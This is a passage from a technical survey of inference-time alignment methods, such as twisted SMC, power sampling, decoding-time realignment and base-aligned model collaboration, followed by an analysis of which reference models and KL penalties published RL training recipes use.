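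With few samples, the proposal also influences the result. If a developer draws 16 answers from the aligned model and picks one according to the weights, the 16 include a harmful answer only 1.6% of the time. The final answer is therefore harmful about 1.1% of the time at Δ/β = 3, instead of 3.2%. If the reward favours harm, the rate is 1.6% instead of 93%. The proposal is in effect a second reference. It protects against a bad reward, but only because 16 draws are too few to reach the target distribution. With 1,000 draws, the harm rate under that reward would be about 60%. A useful answer that is rare under the aligned model would be just as hard to find.

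Real models also differ in style, format and choice of harmless answers, and these differences accumulate with length. If the logarithm of the weight is roughly normal with variance v, the effective sample size is a fraction exp(−v) of the draws, and the KL divergence from the proposal to the target is v/2. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token answer leaves an effective fraction of exp(−20), or two draws in a billion. SMC that resamples every 64 tokens would keep about 8% in each round, provided its scores for unfinished text are good. This loss of effective samples is the main practical obstacle to targeting a tilted pretrained model with draws from a chat model.

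Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, tried a small version of the idea, again with toxic stories and TinyStories-33M. They tilted the model by the tenth power of a classifier's probability that a story is toxic. Because rejection sampling accepted only 0.06% of the model's stories, they sampled with SMC, fine-tuned a copy of the model on the results, and used the copy to propose stories in the next round. To keep the target defined by the original model, they multiplied the potential by the ratio of the original model's probability to the copy's. With the same number of particles, the samples became more toxic from round to round. But the KL divergence from the target to the proposal fell only from 7.97 nats to 7.03 and then to 7.02, so the trained proposal remained far from the target.

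### Rewards on unfinished text

Learned scores require training, so several methods use something simpler. *ARGS* (2024) introduced one of the simplest, which *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses as a baseline. At each step, a reward model scores the text so far with each of the 25 most probable next tokens added. The method multiplies each reward by a weight w, adds the result to the token's logit (its unnormalized log-probability), and picks the token with the highest total. If it sampled using these totals as logits instead, each step would be a tilt of the next-token probabilities with β = 1/w, so the baseline's w settings of 0.5 and 1 correspond to β = 2 and β = 1.

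This differs from a tilt over complete answers in two ways. First, the reward model scores the text so far, while the ideal score averages over what might follow. An opening such as "There are two sides to this" may score well even if most of the reference's completions are bad. Second, always picking the top token gives only one answer per prompt. Controlled decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, addresses the first problem by learning to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, averaged over the model's own completions. Zhao and colleagues point out that picking the best token does not sample from the tilt, even with a perfect score.

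In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate the scores during decoding instead of training them. They run SMC with 16 particles and resample when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. When resampling duplicates a particle with a low reward, they propose a replacement for its latest block, generate two short continuations of both versions, and use these to decide whether to accept the replacement.

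However, the method tilts sharpened versions of the original model, so it does not sample from an exact tilt of that model. Its main loop tilts the model at a low temperature, and its replacement step tilts the fourth power of the model's probability for the whole text. Both kinds of sharpening make the answers the model already favours more dominant, whatever the reward.

### Power sampling

Raising the reference's probabilities to a power can also be the whole method. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) samples from a distribution proportional to π_ref(y)^α, with α = 4 in the main experiments. The paper presents this as an alternative to a reward, but the target is also the reference tilted by its own log-probability with β = 1/(α − 1), because π_ref^α = π_ref × exp((α − 1) log π_ref). At α = 4, β is 1/3. The method works if answers with high probability under the model also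 tend to be correct.

Low-temperature sampling gives a different distribution from the power distribution because it raises each next-token probability to the power α, instead of the probability of each complete answer. Suppose a model can give three two-token answers. One begins with "a" and has a probability of 45%, and the other two begin with "b" and have 27.5% each. At α = 2, low-temperature sampling begins with "a" 40% of the time, which is 0.45² / (0.45² + 0.55²). The power distribution squares the probabilities of the two "b" answers separately, so it begins with "a" 57% of the time, which is 0.45² / (0.45² + 0.275² + 0.275²).

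Karan and Du approximate the power distribution by repeatedly rewriting a draft. They extend the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, they pick a random position ten times, regenerate everything after it with the model at a temperature of 1/4, and accept or reject the new version according to the ratio

min{ 1, [π_ref(new)^α q(old | new)] / [π_ref(old)^α q(new | old)] }

The proposal is a sharpened version of the reference, and the q terms correct for the difference. For an average answer of 679 tokens, the method uses about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

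The table shows results for the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, most of them collected by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues. The benchmarks are competition mathematics (MATH500), short programs (HumanEval) and multiple-choice science questions (GPQA). Scores are the percentage correct at the first attempt.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
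| Best-of-n | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.2 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Power-SMC | 71.6 | 68.3 | 31.3 |
| Reward-guided SMC, without lookahead | 71.0 | 78.7 | 32.3 |
| Reward-guided SMC, with lookahead | 79.0 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
| GRPO training on mathematics | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovers most of the gain from reinforcement learning with no reward and no training, although low temperature alone accounts for 13 of the 21 points it adds. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses particles instead of rewriting to sample from the same target. It runs 7 to 40 times faster and matches or beats the original method in 13 of 16 comparisons.

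The high HumanEval scores for reward-guided SMC are not comparable with the rest, because its reward comes from running unit tests on the code as the model writes it, and unit tests also decide the final score. On GPQA and MATH500, its rewards come from separate models that judge reasoning steps. The baselines may also be unreliable, because Karan and Du report the same ordinary-sampling scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both HumanEval (32.9) and GPQA (27.8), and two different models are unlikely to match on both.

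By the ratio rule, two complete answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% end up at 99.6% and 0.4% when α is 4, so the exact target is narrower than the pretrained model. Yet Karan and Du found that, with many attempts per problem, power sampling solved about as many MATH500 problems as the pretrained model and more than the GRPO-trained model. Some of the variety in its answers may remain because ten rewriting steps per block are too few to reach the target. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original sampler explores slowly. It attributes this to choosing positions uniformly, when the power distribution differs from the model mainly at a few uncertain tokens, and its version concentrates the rewriting there.

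A later test on harder problems showed little benefit. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the same sampler, with α = 4 and ten steps per block, to the pretrained Qwen3-4B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On 30 problems from 2025, the sampler scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and 13.3% for always choosing the most probable token. On 90 problems from earlier years, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text can have a high probability under a language model, so these errors are expected when the model's own probability is the reward.

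Neither paper measured harm, and under the formula the harm rate can rise or fall. Suppose a pretrained model divides a 40% chance of harm evenly among 1,000 texts and the remaining 60% evenly among 100 harmless ones. At α = 4, the harm rate falls to 0.02%. If the 40% is instead divided among 100 texts and the 60% among 1,000, the rate rises to 99.5%. Sharpening favours whichever kind of answer the model phrases in fewer ways, whether or not it is safe.

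### Decoding-time realignment

A developer who has both a supervised model and its aligned version can vary the strength of the alignment while decoding. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula for mixed references, with weight λ on the aligned model and 1 − λ on the supervised one. If the aligned model was trained at β, the mix is the model that ideal training at β/λ would produce. At each token, the method adds λ times the aligned model's logits to 1 − λ times the supervised model's, then samples from the result.

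The weight λ can also be larger than one, which extrapolates beyond the aligned model. In the earlier example with Δ/β = 3, the supervised reference had a harm rate of 10% and the tilted model 0.55%. Setting λ to 0.5 gives 2.4%, and setting it to 2 gives 0.03%. Liu, Guo and colleagues show the effect of λ with Zephyr-7B models and a request for help making a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the output gives instructions, at 1/6 it condemns the crime but offers a general overview, and at 1 it advises against the idea. At 10 it still warns the user but begins to lose coherence. Extrapolation amplifies everything the aligned model learned, including errors, just as a smaller β would.

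Mixing token by token only approximates retraining, but Liu, Guo and colleagues report that the mixed models behave much like models retrained at the corresponding β. They propose using the method to find a promising β with little compute, then training once at that value. Running two models doubles decoding time and memory. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this overhead but performs worse. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to reproduce the mixed next-token probabilities.

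Liu, Guo and colleagues note that a pretrained model could replace the supervised one. The result would then no longer correspond to training at β/λ, because λ would also scale the effect of supervised fine-tuning. If fine-tuning multiplied the odds of answering a question by 100, as in the earlier example, at λ = 2 it would multiply them by 10,000. With a supervised reference, fine-tuning has the same effect at every λ.

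### Switching between a pretrained and an aligned model

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, combine a base model and its aligned version by choosing one of them at each decoding step. To compare the models, they first drew ten answers from each of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for every prompt in a set of open-ended chat prompts, then grouped answers with the same meaning. A reward model scored the quality of each answer.

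| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (pretrained) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (aligned) | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The pretrained model is reported to have 3.15 times the diversity, and the aligned model 5.95 times the quality. The diversity ratio is meaningful because it compares counts, but the quality ratio is not, because a reward has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would reduce the quality ratio to 1.6 without changing any comparison between answers. The gap of 6.3 reward points is more useful.

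Their method uses a simple rule, called a router, to decide which model writes the next token. In the best version, the aligned model writes the token if the top candidate is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the pretrained model writes it when its own highest next-token probability is below a threshold γ, and the aligned model writes it when that probability is above γ. This is meant to use the pretrained model where many continuations are plausible. Raising γ increases diversity because the pretrained model writes more of the tokens. The models can switch only at word boundaries, because they may split words into tokens differently.

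This procedure uses no reward, and the result is not a tilt of either model. But it defines a next-token distribution that a developer can compute by running both models. In principle, that distribution could serve as a reference for KL-regularized training, though Wang and colleagues did not try this.

Wang and colleagues judged each method by the curve it traces between diversity and quality as its setting changes, averaged over 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. Their main indicator is the area under that curve, which they call coverage (unrelated to a reference's coverage of good answers). The area was 0.403 for their method, 0.261 for the strongest baseline, 0.186 for the aligned model at different temperatures and 0.098 for the pretrained model. Their second indicator is the share of the best achievable trade-offs that come from each method. Their method led for diversity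 of meaning, with 40.5% against the aligned model's 29.2%, but the aligned model led for diversity of wording, with 49.0% against 24.9%. They attribute the aligned model's lead to high temperatures, which produce long, low-quality text full of unusual words.

The choice of router matters less than the pairing of models. In a test on one dataset, a router that chose at random had an area of 0.451, close to the best router's 0.474, so most of the area apparently comes from having a pretrained model in the mixture. The random router did supply fewer of the best trade-offs for diversity of meaning, 17.0% against the best router's 31.3%.

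Four human annotators rated the combined method's answers higher than the aligned model's on a five-point quality scale, at 4.04 against 2.83 on one dataset and 3.83 against 3.44 on another. They also preferred its sets of answers for diversity, 79% of the time on the first dataset and 64% on the second. They agreed closely about quality but only weakly about diversity. The aligned model's average reward in this comparison was 5.93, chosen to be close to the combined method's 5.85. That is well below the 7.62 in the pilot, so the aligned model may have been running at a raised temperature. If so, the ratings show that the combined method beats a chat model forced to be diverse, but not that it matches a chat model at its best.

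Wang and colleagues did not measure harm, but they warn that greater diversity could amplify harmful output without additional filters. In their analysis, the pretrained model contributes most at the beginning of an answer. Qi and colleagues, cited by Maini and colleagues, found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. The method may therefore give the pretrained model the most influence at the point where the aligned model would refuse.

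### Which model each method tilts

| Method | Reference in the experiments or formula | Source of the candidates | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC, Zhao and colleagues | Pretrained TinyStories-33M and GPT2-Medium | The reference, with or without learned scores | A classifier |
| Self-distilled SMC, Kim and colleagues | Pretrained TinyStories-33M | A copy fine-tuned on earlier samples | A toxicity classifier |
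| Reward-guided SMC, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, sharpened | The same model at low temperature | Models that judge reasoning steps, or unit tests |
| Token-level guidance, *ARGS* | Whichever model is decoding | Its 25 most probable tokens | A reward model |
| Controlled decoding | Whichever model is decoding | The same model | A learned prediction of the final reward |
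| Best-of-n | Whichever model is sampled | The same model | Any score for a complete answer |
| Decoding-time realignment, Liu, Guo and colleagues | A supervised model | A token-level mix of the supervised and aligned models | The reward implied by the aligned model |
| Power sampling, Karan and Du | Pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | The same model at low temperature | The reference's own log-probability |
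| Base-aligned collaboration, Wang and colleagues | None | The pretrained or the aligned model, token by token | None |

These experiments use reference models from all three groups, but none applies the same reward-guided method to both a pretrained model and its own chat version. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues tested three models that differ in pretraining and specialization, so comparing the results cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

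Karan and Du come closest to comparing power sampling on pretrained and aligned models. They describe all three of their models as base models, but Phi-3.5-mini-instruct has already been through post-training. Compared with low-temperature sampling, power sampling added 7.8 points on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 3.0 for Phi. On HumanEval, the gains were 9.8, 6.1 and 14.7 points, so Phi gained least on MATH500 and most on HumanEval. On AlpacaEval 2, power sampling scored higher than low-temperature sampling on both Qwen models but slightly lower on Phi (17.65 against 18.15). Phi also comes from a different model family, and GRPO training reduced its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, which suggests that its baseline was unusual in other ways.

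Wang and colleagues replaced the pretrained model in their pair with a second aligned one, using the same router to combine aligned models from the Llama 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The area under the trade-off curve fell from 0.474 to 0.014, below the 0.200 that a single aligned model reached by changing its temperature. Much of this drop comes from the metric, because switching between two similar models changes the output very little and so produces only a short curve. The new pair also supplied only 5.7% of the best trade-offs, against 50.9% for the pair with a pretrained model, so a second chat model did not provide the variety that the pretrained one did.

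## What published training recipes use as the reference

Most training recipes in developers' model reports use the model that enters the reinforcement-learning stage as the reference. Several replace it during training, and many recent recipes have no KL penalty.

### From an adjustable penalty to a small fixed one

KL penalties are older than chat models. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, traces them to dialogue agents that Jaques and colleagues trained in 2017. The first paper to train language models on human preferences with reinforcement learning, by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, did not fix β. It set a target distance from the reference and adjusted β during training:

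e = clip( (KL − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_new = β (1 + 0.1 e)

If the target is 10 nats and the model has reached 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. Clipping limits each change to 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 adjustments. Runs with different random seeds end at about the same distance from the reference, which makes them easier to compare. With this design, the developer directly chooses the reference and the size of the region around it, so the size doesn't depend on the reward's scale.

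For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI's developers kept the KL penalty and added γ E[log π(x)] to the objective, where x is a document from the pretraining corpus, to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks. Up to a constant, this term is −γ D_KL(data ‖ π), so it pulls the model towards the pretraining text. Unlike the mixed references discussed earlier, the two terms act on different inputs, with the KL penalty applied to users' prompts and the new term to pretraining documents. Llama 2's developers (2023) changed the reward model instead, requiring a larger gap in score between answers that raters had judged to be further apart.

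Lambert notes that most such additions disappeared in the next generation of models. The KL penalty lasted longer, usually with a small fixed β. The open-instruct training code, for example, applies β = 0.05 directly in the loss.

Lambert writes in the *Regularization* chapter of his textbook that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. The order of a recipe's stages therefore often determines which kind of reference it uses. In Tülu 3, reinforcement learning came after DPO, so under the usual convention the reference in that stage was already an aligned model.

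### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a KL penalty, as do *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025), on a 4.5-billion-parameter Polish model, and *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), on NVIDIA's recipe for prolonged training, also use one. *Olmo 3* drops the penalty, as do *GLM-5* (2026), on a large Chinese model for coding and agent work, and *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for models that operate a computer terminal.

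In the table, "by convention" means that the entry rests on the usual practice of taking the starting model as the reference.

| Recipe | Date | Stage | Starting model | Reference | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 32B | 2025 | Verifiable rewards | Aligned (DPO) | Starting model, by convention | 0.1 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | January 2025 | Verifiable rewards | Pretrained | Starting model, by convention, then copies of the latest model | 0.001 in a 32B version |
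| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 | January 2025 | Verifiable and learned rewards | Supervised | Starting model, by convention, then copies of the latest model | No value given |
| *Bielik v3 Small* | May 2025 | Polish mathematics | The 4.5B model | "Pre-trained model before fine-tuning" | 0.001 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | July 2025 | Verifiable rewards, prolonged | Supervised | Starting model, by convention, then copies of the latest model | 0.0001 |
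| *Olmo 3* | December 2025 | Verifiable rewards | Aligned (DPO) | None | 0 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment together | Supervised | Not identified | Varies by domain, sometimes 0 |
| *GLM-5* | February 2026 | Reasoning | Supervised | None | 0 |
| *Tmax* | June 2026 | Terminal tasks | Open models of 2B to 27B | None | 0 |

In *Bielik v3 Small*, "pre-trained" could mean either a model before any post-training or the model before this stage of reinforcement learning.

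The coefficients in the last column are hard to compare because the penalty grows with the length of the answer. At the 0.1 nats per token of the earlier example, the penalty on a 300-token answer is 3 points of reward at β = 0.1. On a 5,000-token answer, it is 50 points at β = 0.1, 0.5 at 0.001 and 0.05 at 0.0001. Some of the fall in β since early 2025 may therefore just reflect the much longer answers of reasoning models.

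The recipes also scale the reward differently. DeepSeek-R1's formula for GRPO computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If half of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the reward. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, and the reward is multiplied by about four. A β of 0.001 then acts like 0.0005 on the first prompt and 0.00024 on the second, so the penalty is weaker on the harder prompt. Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 leave out the division.

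### DeepSeek's moving reference

R1-Zero is the closest published case to a pretrained reference. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, using rules to check the answers. DeepSeek expected the model to move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, so it periodically replaced the reference with the latest model to balance exploration against stability.

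*DeepSeek-R1* gives exact settings only for a smaller version, R1-Zero-Qwen-32B. The developers replaced that model's reference every 400 steps. Each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the model trained on 204,800 answers between resets. The main R1-Zero run lasted more than 8,000 steps. At the same interval, it would have had about 20 resets, and the pretrained model would have been the reference for only a small part of the run. If that run also used a β of 0.001, the product rule gives an equivalent single β of about 0.00005.

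DeepSeek's developers also explain why they put the penalty in the loss instead of the reward. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, so longer answers lose more reward. At 0.1 nats per token and β = 0.001, every extra 1,000 tokens would lower the reward by 0.1 points, which discourages the long reasoning they wanted. GRPO differentiates the penalty at each token while treating the sampled text as fixed. The penalty still pulls the model towards the reference at every token, but the gradient doesn't directly push it to stop earlier.

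To build the full R1, the developers first fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a small set of reasoning examples and then applied reinforcement learning. They sampled answers from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and used them in a second round of supervised fine-tuning, which started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base. These answers made up about 600,000 of the roughly 800,000 examples in that round. A final stage of reinforcement learning produced R1. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 59.0% after the first fine-tuning, 74.0% after the first reinforcement learning, 78.1% after the second fine-tuning and 79.8% at the end.

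The second fine-tuning started from the pretrained weights but kept the gains in reasoning, because the model learned to imitate answers from one that could already reason. The reference for the last stage was therefore trained by supervised learning, but much of its behaviour was copied from a reward-trained model. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses the same idea on a larger scale. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain with reinforcement learning, then trained the final model on the specialists' answers. The distinction between supervised and aligned references is much less sharp in these recipes than in theory.

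When DeepSeek trained against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. Where DeepSeek had no reliable reward, it protected against this mainly by using human-written supervised data and running reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps, rather than through the KL penalty.

### A corrected penalty in DeepSeek-V3.2

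As the earlier look at GRPO code showed, the standard estimate of the KL penalty has the gradient of the opposite divergence, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π). *DeepSeek-V3.2* fixes this by multiplying the estimate by π/π_old, where π_old is the copy of the model that produced the sample:

(π/π_old) × [ π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1 ]

The average of this over samples from π_old is exactly D_KL(π ‖ π_ref). The factor π/π_old also depends on the weights, so the gradient now has the right direction too.

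The correction matters most for tokens that the trained model makes much less likely than the reference does. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives it 0.01. If the model samples this token, the uncorrected gradient pushes its log-probability up with a weight of 0.5/0.01 − 1 = 49. With the correction, and with π close to π_old, the weight is log 50, or 3.9. At a trained probability of 0.0001, the weights are 4,999 without the correction and 8.5 with it. DeepSeek's developers blame the very large uncorrected weights for noisy updates that gradually degrade the model's samples.

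With the corrected penalty, the developers found that different domains benefit from different values of β, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all could give better results. This finding is useful because the same training stage also included general tasks scored by a learned reward model, but they do not report the values of β or the size of the differences.

### NVIDIA's prolonged training

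*Scaling Up RL* makes the most explicit published case for keeping the penalty and resetting the reference. Its starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the 800,000 examples described above. The starting model is therefore a supervised model that imitates a reward-trained one.

The NVIDIA researchers trained the model with GRPO on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and checkable instructions. They set β to 0.0001, sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 1.2, and used about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight successive runs. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they reset the reference to a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimizer's state. They also used the resets to change the recipe, for example by adding instruction data, penalizing answers that never ended,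 or doubling the number of samples.

Several groups had already argued for dropping the KL penalty, because a model naturally moves away from its reference as it learns to reason at length. NVIDIA's researchers thought this argument applied mostly to pretrained models. Their starting model could already write coherent reasoning, so they saw more value in staying near it. They also observed that the penalty came to dominate the loss as training went on and slowed learning, so they reset the reference model.

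The argument is plausible, but the formula gives it little support at this β. Suppose a useful style of reasoning has a probability of 1% under a pretrained reference and 90% under a tuned one. Making it nearly certain then adds 4.6 nats to the KL divergence from the pretrained reference and 0.1 to the divergence from the tuned one. At β = 0.0001, both penalties are below 0.0005 points of reward. The difference could still matter if it accumulated over thousands of tokens or affected the path of training, but the researchers never ran the recipe on a pretrained model.

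Their evidence for the penalty comes from an experiment on entropy collapse, in which a model's next-token probabilities narrow early in training and it stops exploring. They compared plain GRPO with three remedies:

- a KL penalty with β = 0.0001
- a higher cap on how far an update can raise a token's probability, a technique from an earlier recipe called DAPO
- an entropy bonus that switches on when entropy falls below a target

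All three reduced the collapse to some degree. The final recipe combines the KL penalty with the higher cap, but the experiment does not compare that combination with the cap alone. The experiment is fair evidence that a small KL penalty can preserve entropy, but weaker evidence that a developer who already uses the cap also needs the penalty. The estimator may also help explain the result. NVIDIA gives the uncorrected formula, whose gradient pushes the model to keep giving probability to whatever the reference would produce.

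The main evidence for the resets is that scores on the Codeforces validation problems dropped sharply when the researchers continued the first run without a reset, but kept improving in a second run that began with one and otherwise had the same settings. This was a single run, and the reset changed the optimizer's state as well as the reference, so either change could explain the improvement. The controlled experiments by Ackermann and colleagues are better evidence about the reference, although they used much shorter runs.

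The finished model improved on its starting point by an average of 14.7 points in mathematics (15.7 according to the results section), 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model kept putting its answers in the wrong kind of marker. These gains show that the whole recipe worked on a small model, but not how much the reference contributed.

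### A theory of why resets help

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the final target. They measure coverage by the average number of draws needed to find a best answer. In their main example, the starting model has good coverage, needing at most six draws on average. They train it with the exact gradient of the KL-regularized objective, using the starting model as a fixed reference. If the penalty is weak enough for the model to end up close to the best reward, or if there is no penalty, the best answer first becomes exponentially rare, even while the average reward rises. Since the gradient depends on how often the model produces that answer, learning nearly stops.

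A developer with a fixed reference needs a β of order ε or smaller to come within ε of the best reward. With a penalty this weak, the model can give the best answer too little probability during training, and the penalty pulls it back noticeably only after coverage has collapsed. A strong penalty would prevent this but would also keep the model close to where it started.

Resets allow a strong penalty without that limit, because each round makes a small, safe improvement and the next round starts from the improved model. If every round is accurate enough, the gap to the best reward after T rounds is at most β log(2C)/T, where C is the starting model's average number of draws. With β = 1, C = 6 and a target gap of 0.01, this takes 249 rounds. Under the theorem, the chance of a best answer also stays at least half its original level on most prompts.

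This could explain why Ackermann and colleagues found resets better than any fixed β, but it fits the published recipes less well. Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek and NVIDIA as examples of resets, but their theory calls for a β comparable to the reward's range and many rounds, while these recipes use a β of 0.001 or 0.0001 and far fewer resets. The theory also requires each round to end very close to its ideal tilt, within about six billionths of a nat in the example with 249 rounds. The guarantees for complete algorithms also assume a simplified model in which training changes only a final layer on top of fixed features.

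### Kimi and the implicit reference

Moonshot AI's Kimi models are harder to classify. Lambert writes that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference model. Huang and colleagues, however, count the methods in two Kimi reports from 2025 among the algorithms that reset their reference, because the reference is built into the loss. For an answer y that the latest copy of the model, π_t, has produced, the loss has the form

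( log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − (r(y) − b)/β )²

where b is a baseline. If b equals β log Z and the loss reaches zero for every answer, π is exactly the tilt of π_t. In the three-output example at β = 1, log Z is 0.68, so the target log-ratios for A, B and C are −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32. Applying them to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, the same tilt as before. A simpler version takes the average reward as the baseline, here 0.4. The three targets would then produce probabilities that add up to 1.33, so no model can meet them all and the fit is approximate.

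The two descriptions are compatible. These recipes have no separate penalty and no fixed reference model, but the target of each update is still a tilt of the copy that generated the samples. Zhang's method, from the section on repeated tilts, is similar, and in both cases nothing keeps the model close to its starting point.

### Reasons for dropping the penalty

Recipes that drop the KL penalty do so mainly because their rewards are verifiable. Lambert argues that such rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models, so a penalty is less necessary. The Olmo 3 developers removed the penalty and saw neither overoptimization nor unstable training. The earlier experiment on school mathematics is consistent with this, since the penalty helped only when a weak language model replaced the rule-based checker.

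Some developers also want the model to move away from its reference. GLM-5's developers removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Olmo 3's wanted less restricted updates. *Sharing is Caring* (2025), in which several models learn from each other's answers, reports that training was more efficient without the penalty in early experiments.

The penalty also takes compute. DeepSeek's training system, for example, has to load the reference after sampling and move it out of GPU memory before the next stage. This is a considerable burden for a very large model, but GLM-5 and Olmo 3 justify their choice by faster learning, not by saved compute.

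Tool use has shifted developers' main worry to drift between the model in training and the model that generates its samples. In a long task, the two can differ slightly because they run on different software or because the sampling model is a few updates behind. Lambert reports that training in the Tmax experiments became less stable when tasks took more than 10 turns, but not when they took fewer than five. Several recipes therefore limit distance from the sampling model. GLM-5 ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the training and sampling software. Its report writes this threshold as β = 2, which is easy to mistake for a KL coefficient. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a KL penalty and also discards below-average answers when the model in training has moved too far from the model that sampled them.

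Tmax is one of the few recipes whose developers measured what they lost by dropping the KL penalty. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set its coefficient β to zero. Their 9-billion-parameter model solved 33% of the tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark.

### References that remain after the penalty has gone

A recipe with no KL penalty in reinforcement learning can still use a reference model in another stage. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, reran the post-training of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Its DPO stage started from the supervised model with β = 5, and reinforcement learning then started from the DPO model. At the DPO optimum, the model's log-odds between two answers differ from the reference's by the log-odds of people's preference divided by β. If people prefer one answer by 20 to 1, the difference is 0.6 nats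 at β = 5, but 30 nats at the β of 0.1 that Bielik's developers used in a variant of DPO. A DPO stage with β = 5 therefore keeps the model very close to its reference on such pairs, although the reinforcement learning that follows has no KL penalty to keep it there.

GLM-5 brings references back at the end. After separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, its developers found that each new objective could erode skills from earlier stages. They added a final stage in which checkpoints from the earlier stages act as teachers. The model answers prompts from a teacher's own training set, and in place of a reward each token receives

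log( π_teacher / π )

Averaged over the model's own samples, this is −D_KL(π ‖ π_teacher) for the next token. The final stage is therefore a KL penalty with no reward, and its reference models have already had supervised or reward training. Each prompt has a single teacher, which avoids geometric mixing, where an answer that is rare under one reference becomes rare in the mix. The developers do not compare this method with a run that kept a KL penalty throughout, so it is unclear whether such a penalty would have prevented the loss of skills.

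### How much a recipe can prove

Published recipes do not follow the suggestion from NVIDIA's researchers to drop the KL penalty for pretrained models and keep it for tuned ones. Training for R1-Zero started from a pretrained model and kept the penalty, while training for Olmo 3 and GLM-5 started from tuned models and dropped it. All three recipes produced strong models, but this shows only that the parts of each recipe work together. We can't tell from it how the same run would have gone with another reference, and none of the reports compares a pretrained, a supervised and an aligned reference from the same starting point.

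Agreement between recipes is also limited evidence, since some teams borrow settings from each other. Olmo 3 cites DAPO and GLM-4.5, the predecessor of GLM-5, as precedents for removing the penalty, and *Sharing is Caring* also credits DAPO. When a team adopts a setting because another team reported success with it, the second report is not a fully independent test. Huang and colleagues observe that the recipes for leading open models show little consensus even on which objective to optimize.

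The table covers only developers that release their models' weights, so it doesn't show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their flagship models. These companies may rely more on learned rewards for conversation and safety, where the case for a KL penalty is stronger, and they could choose quite different references.
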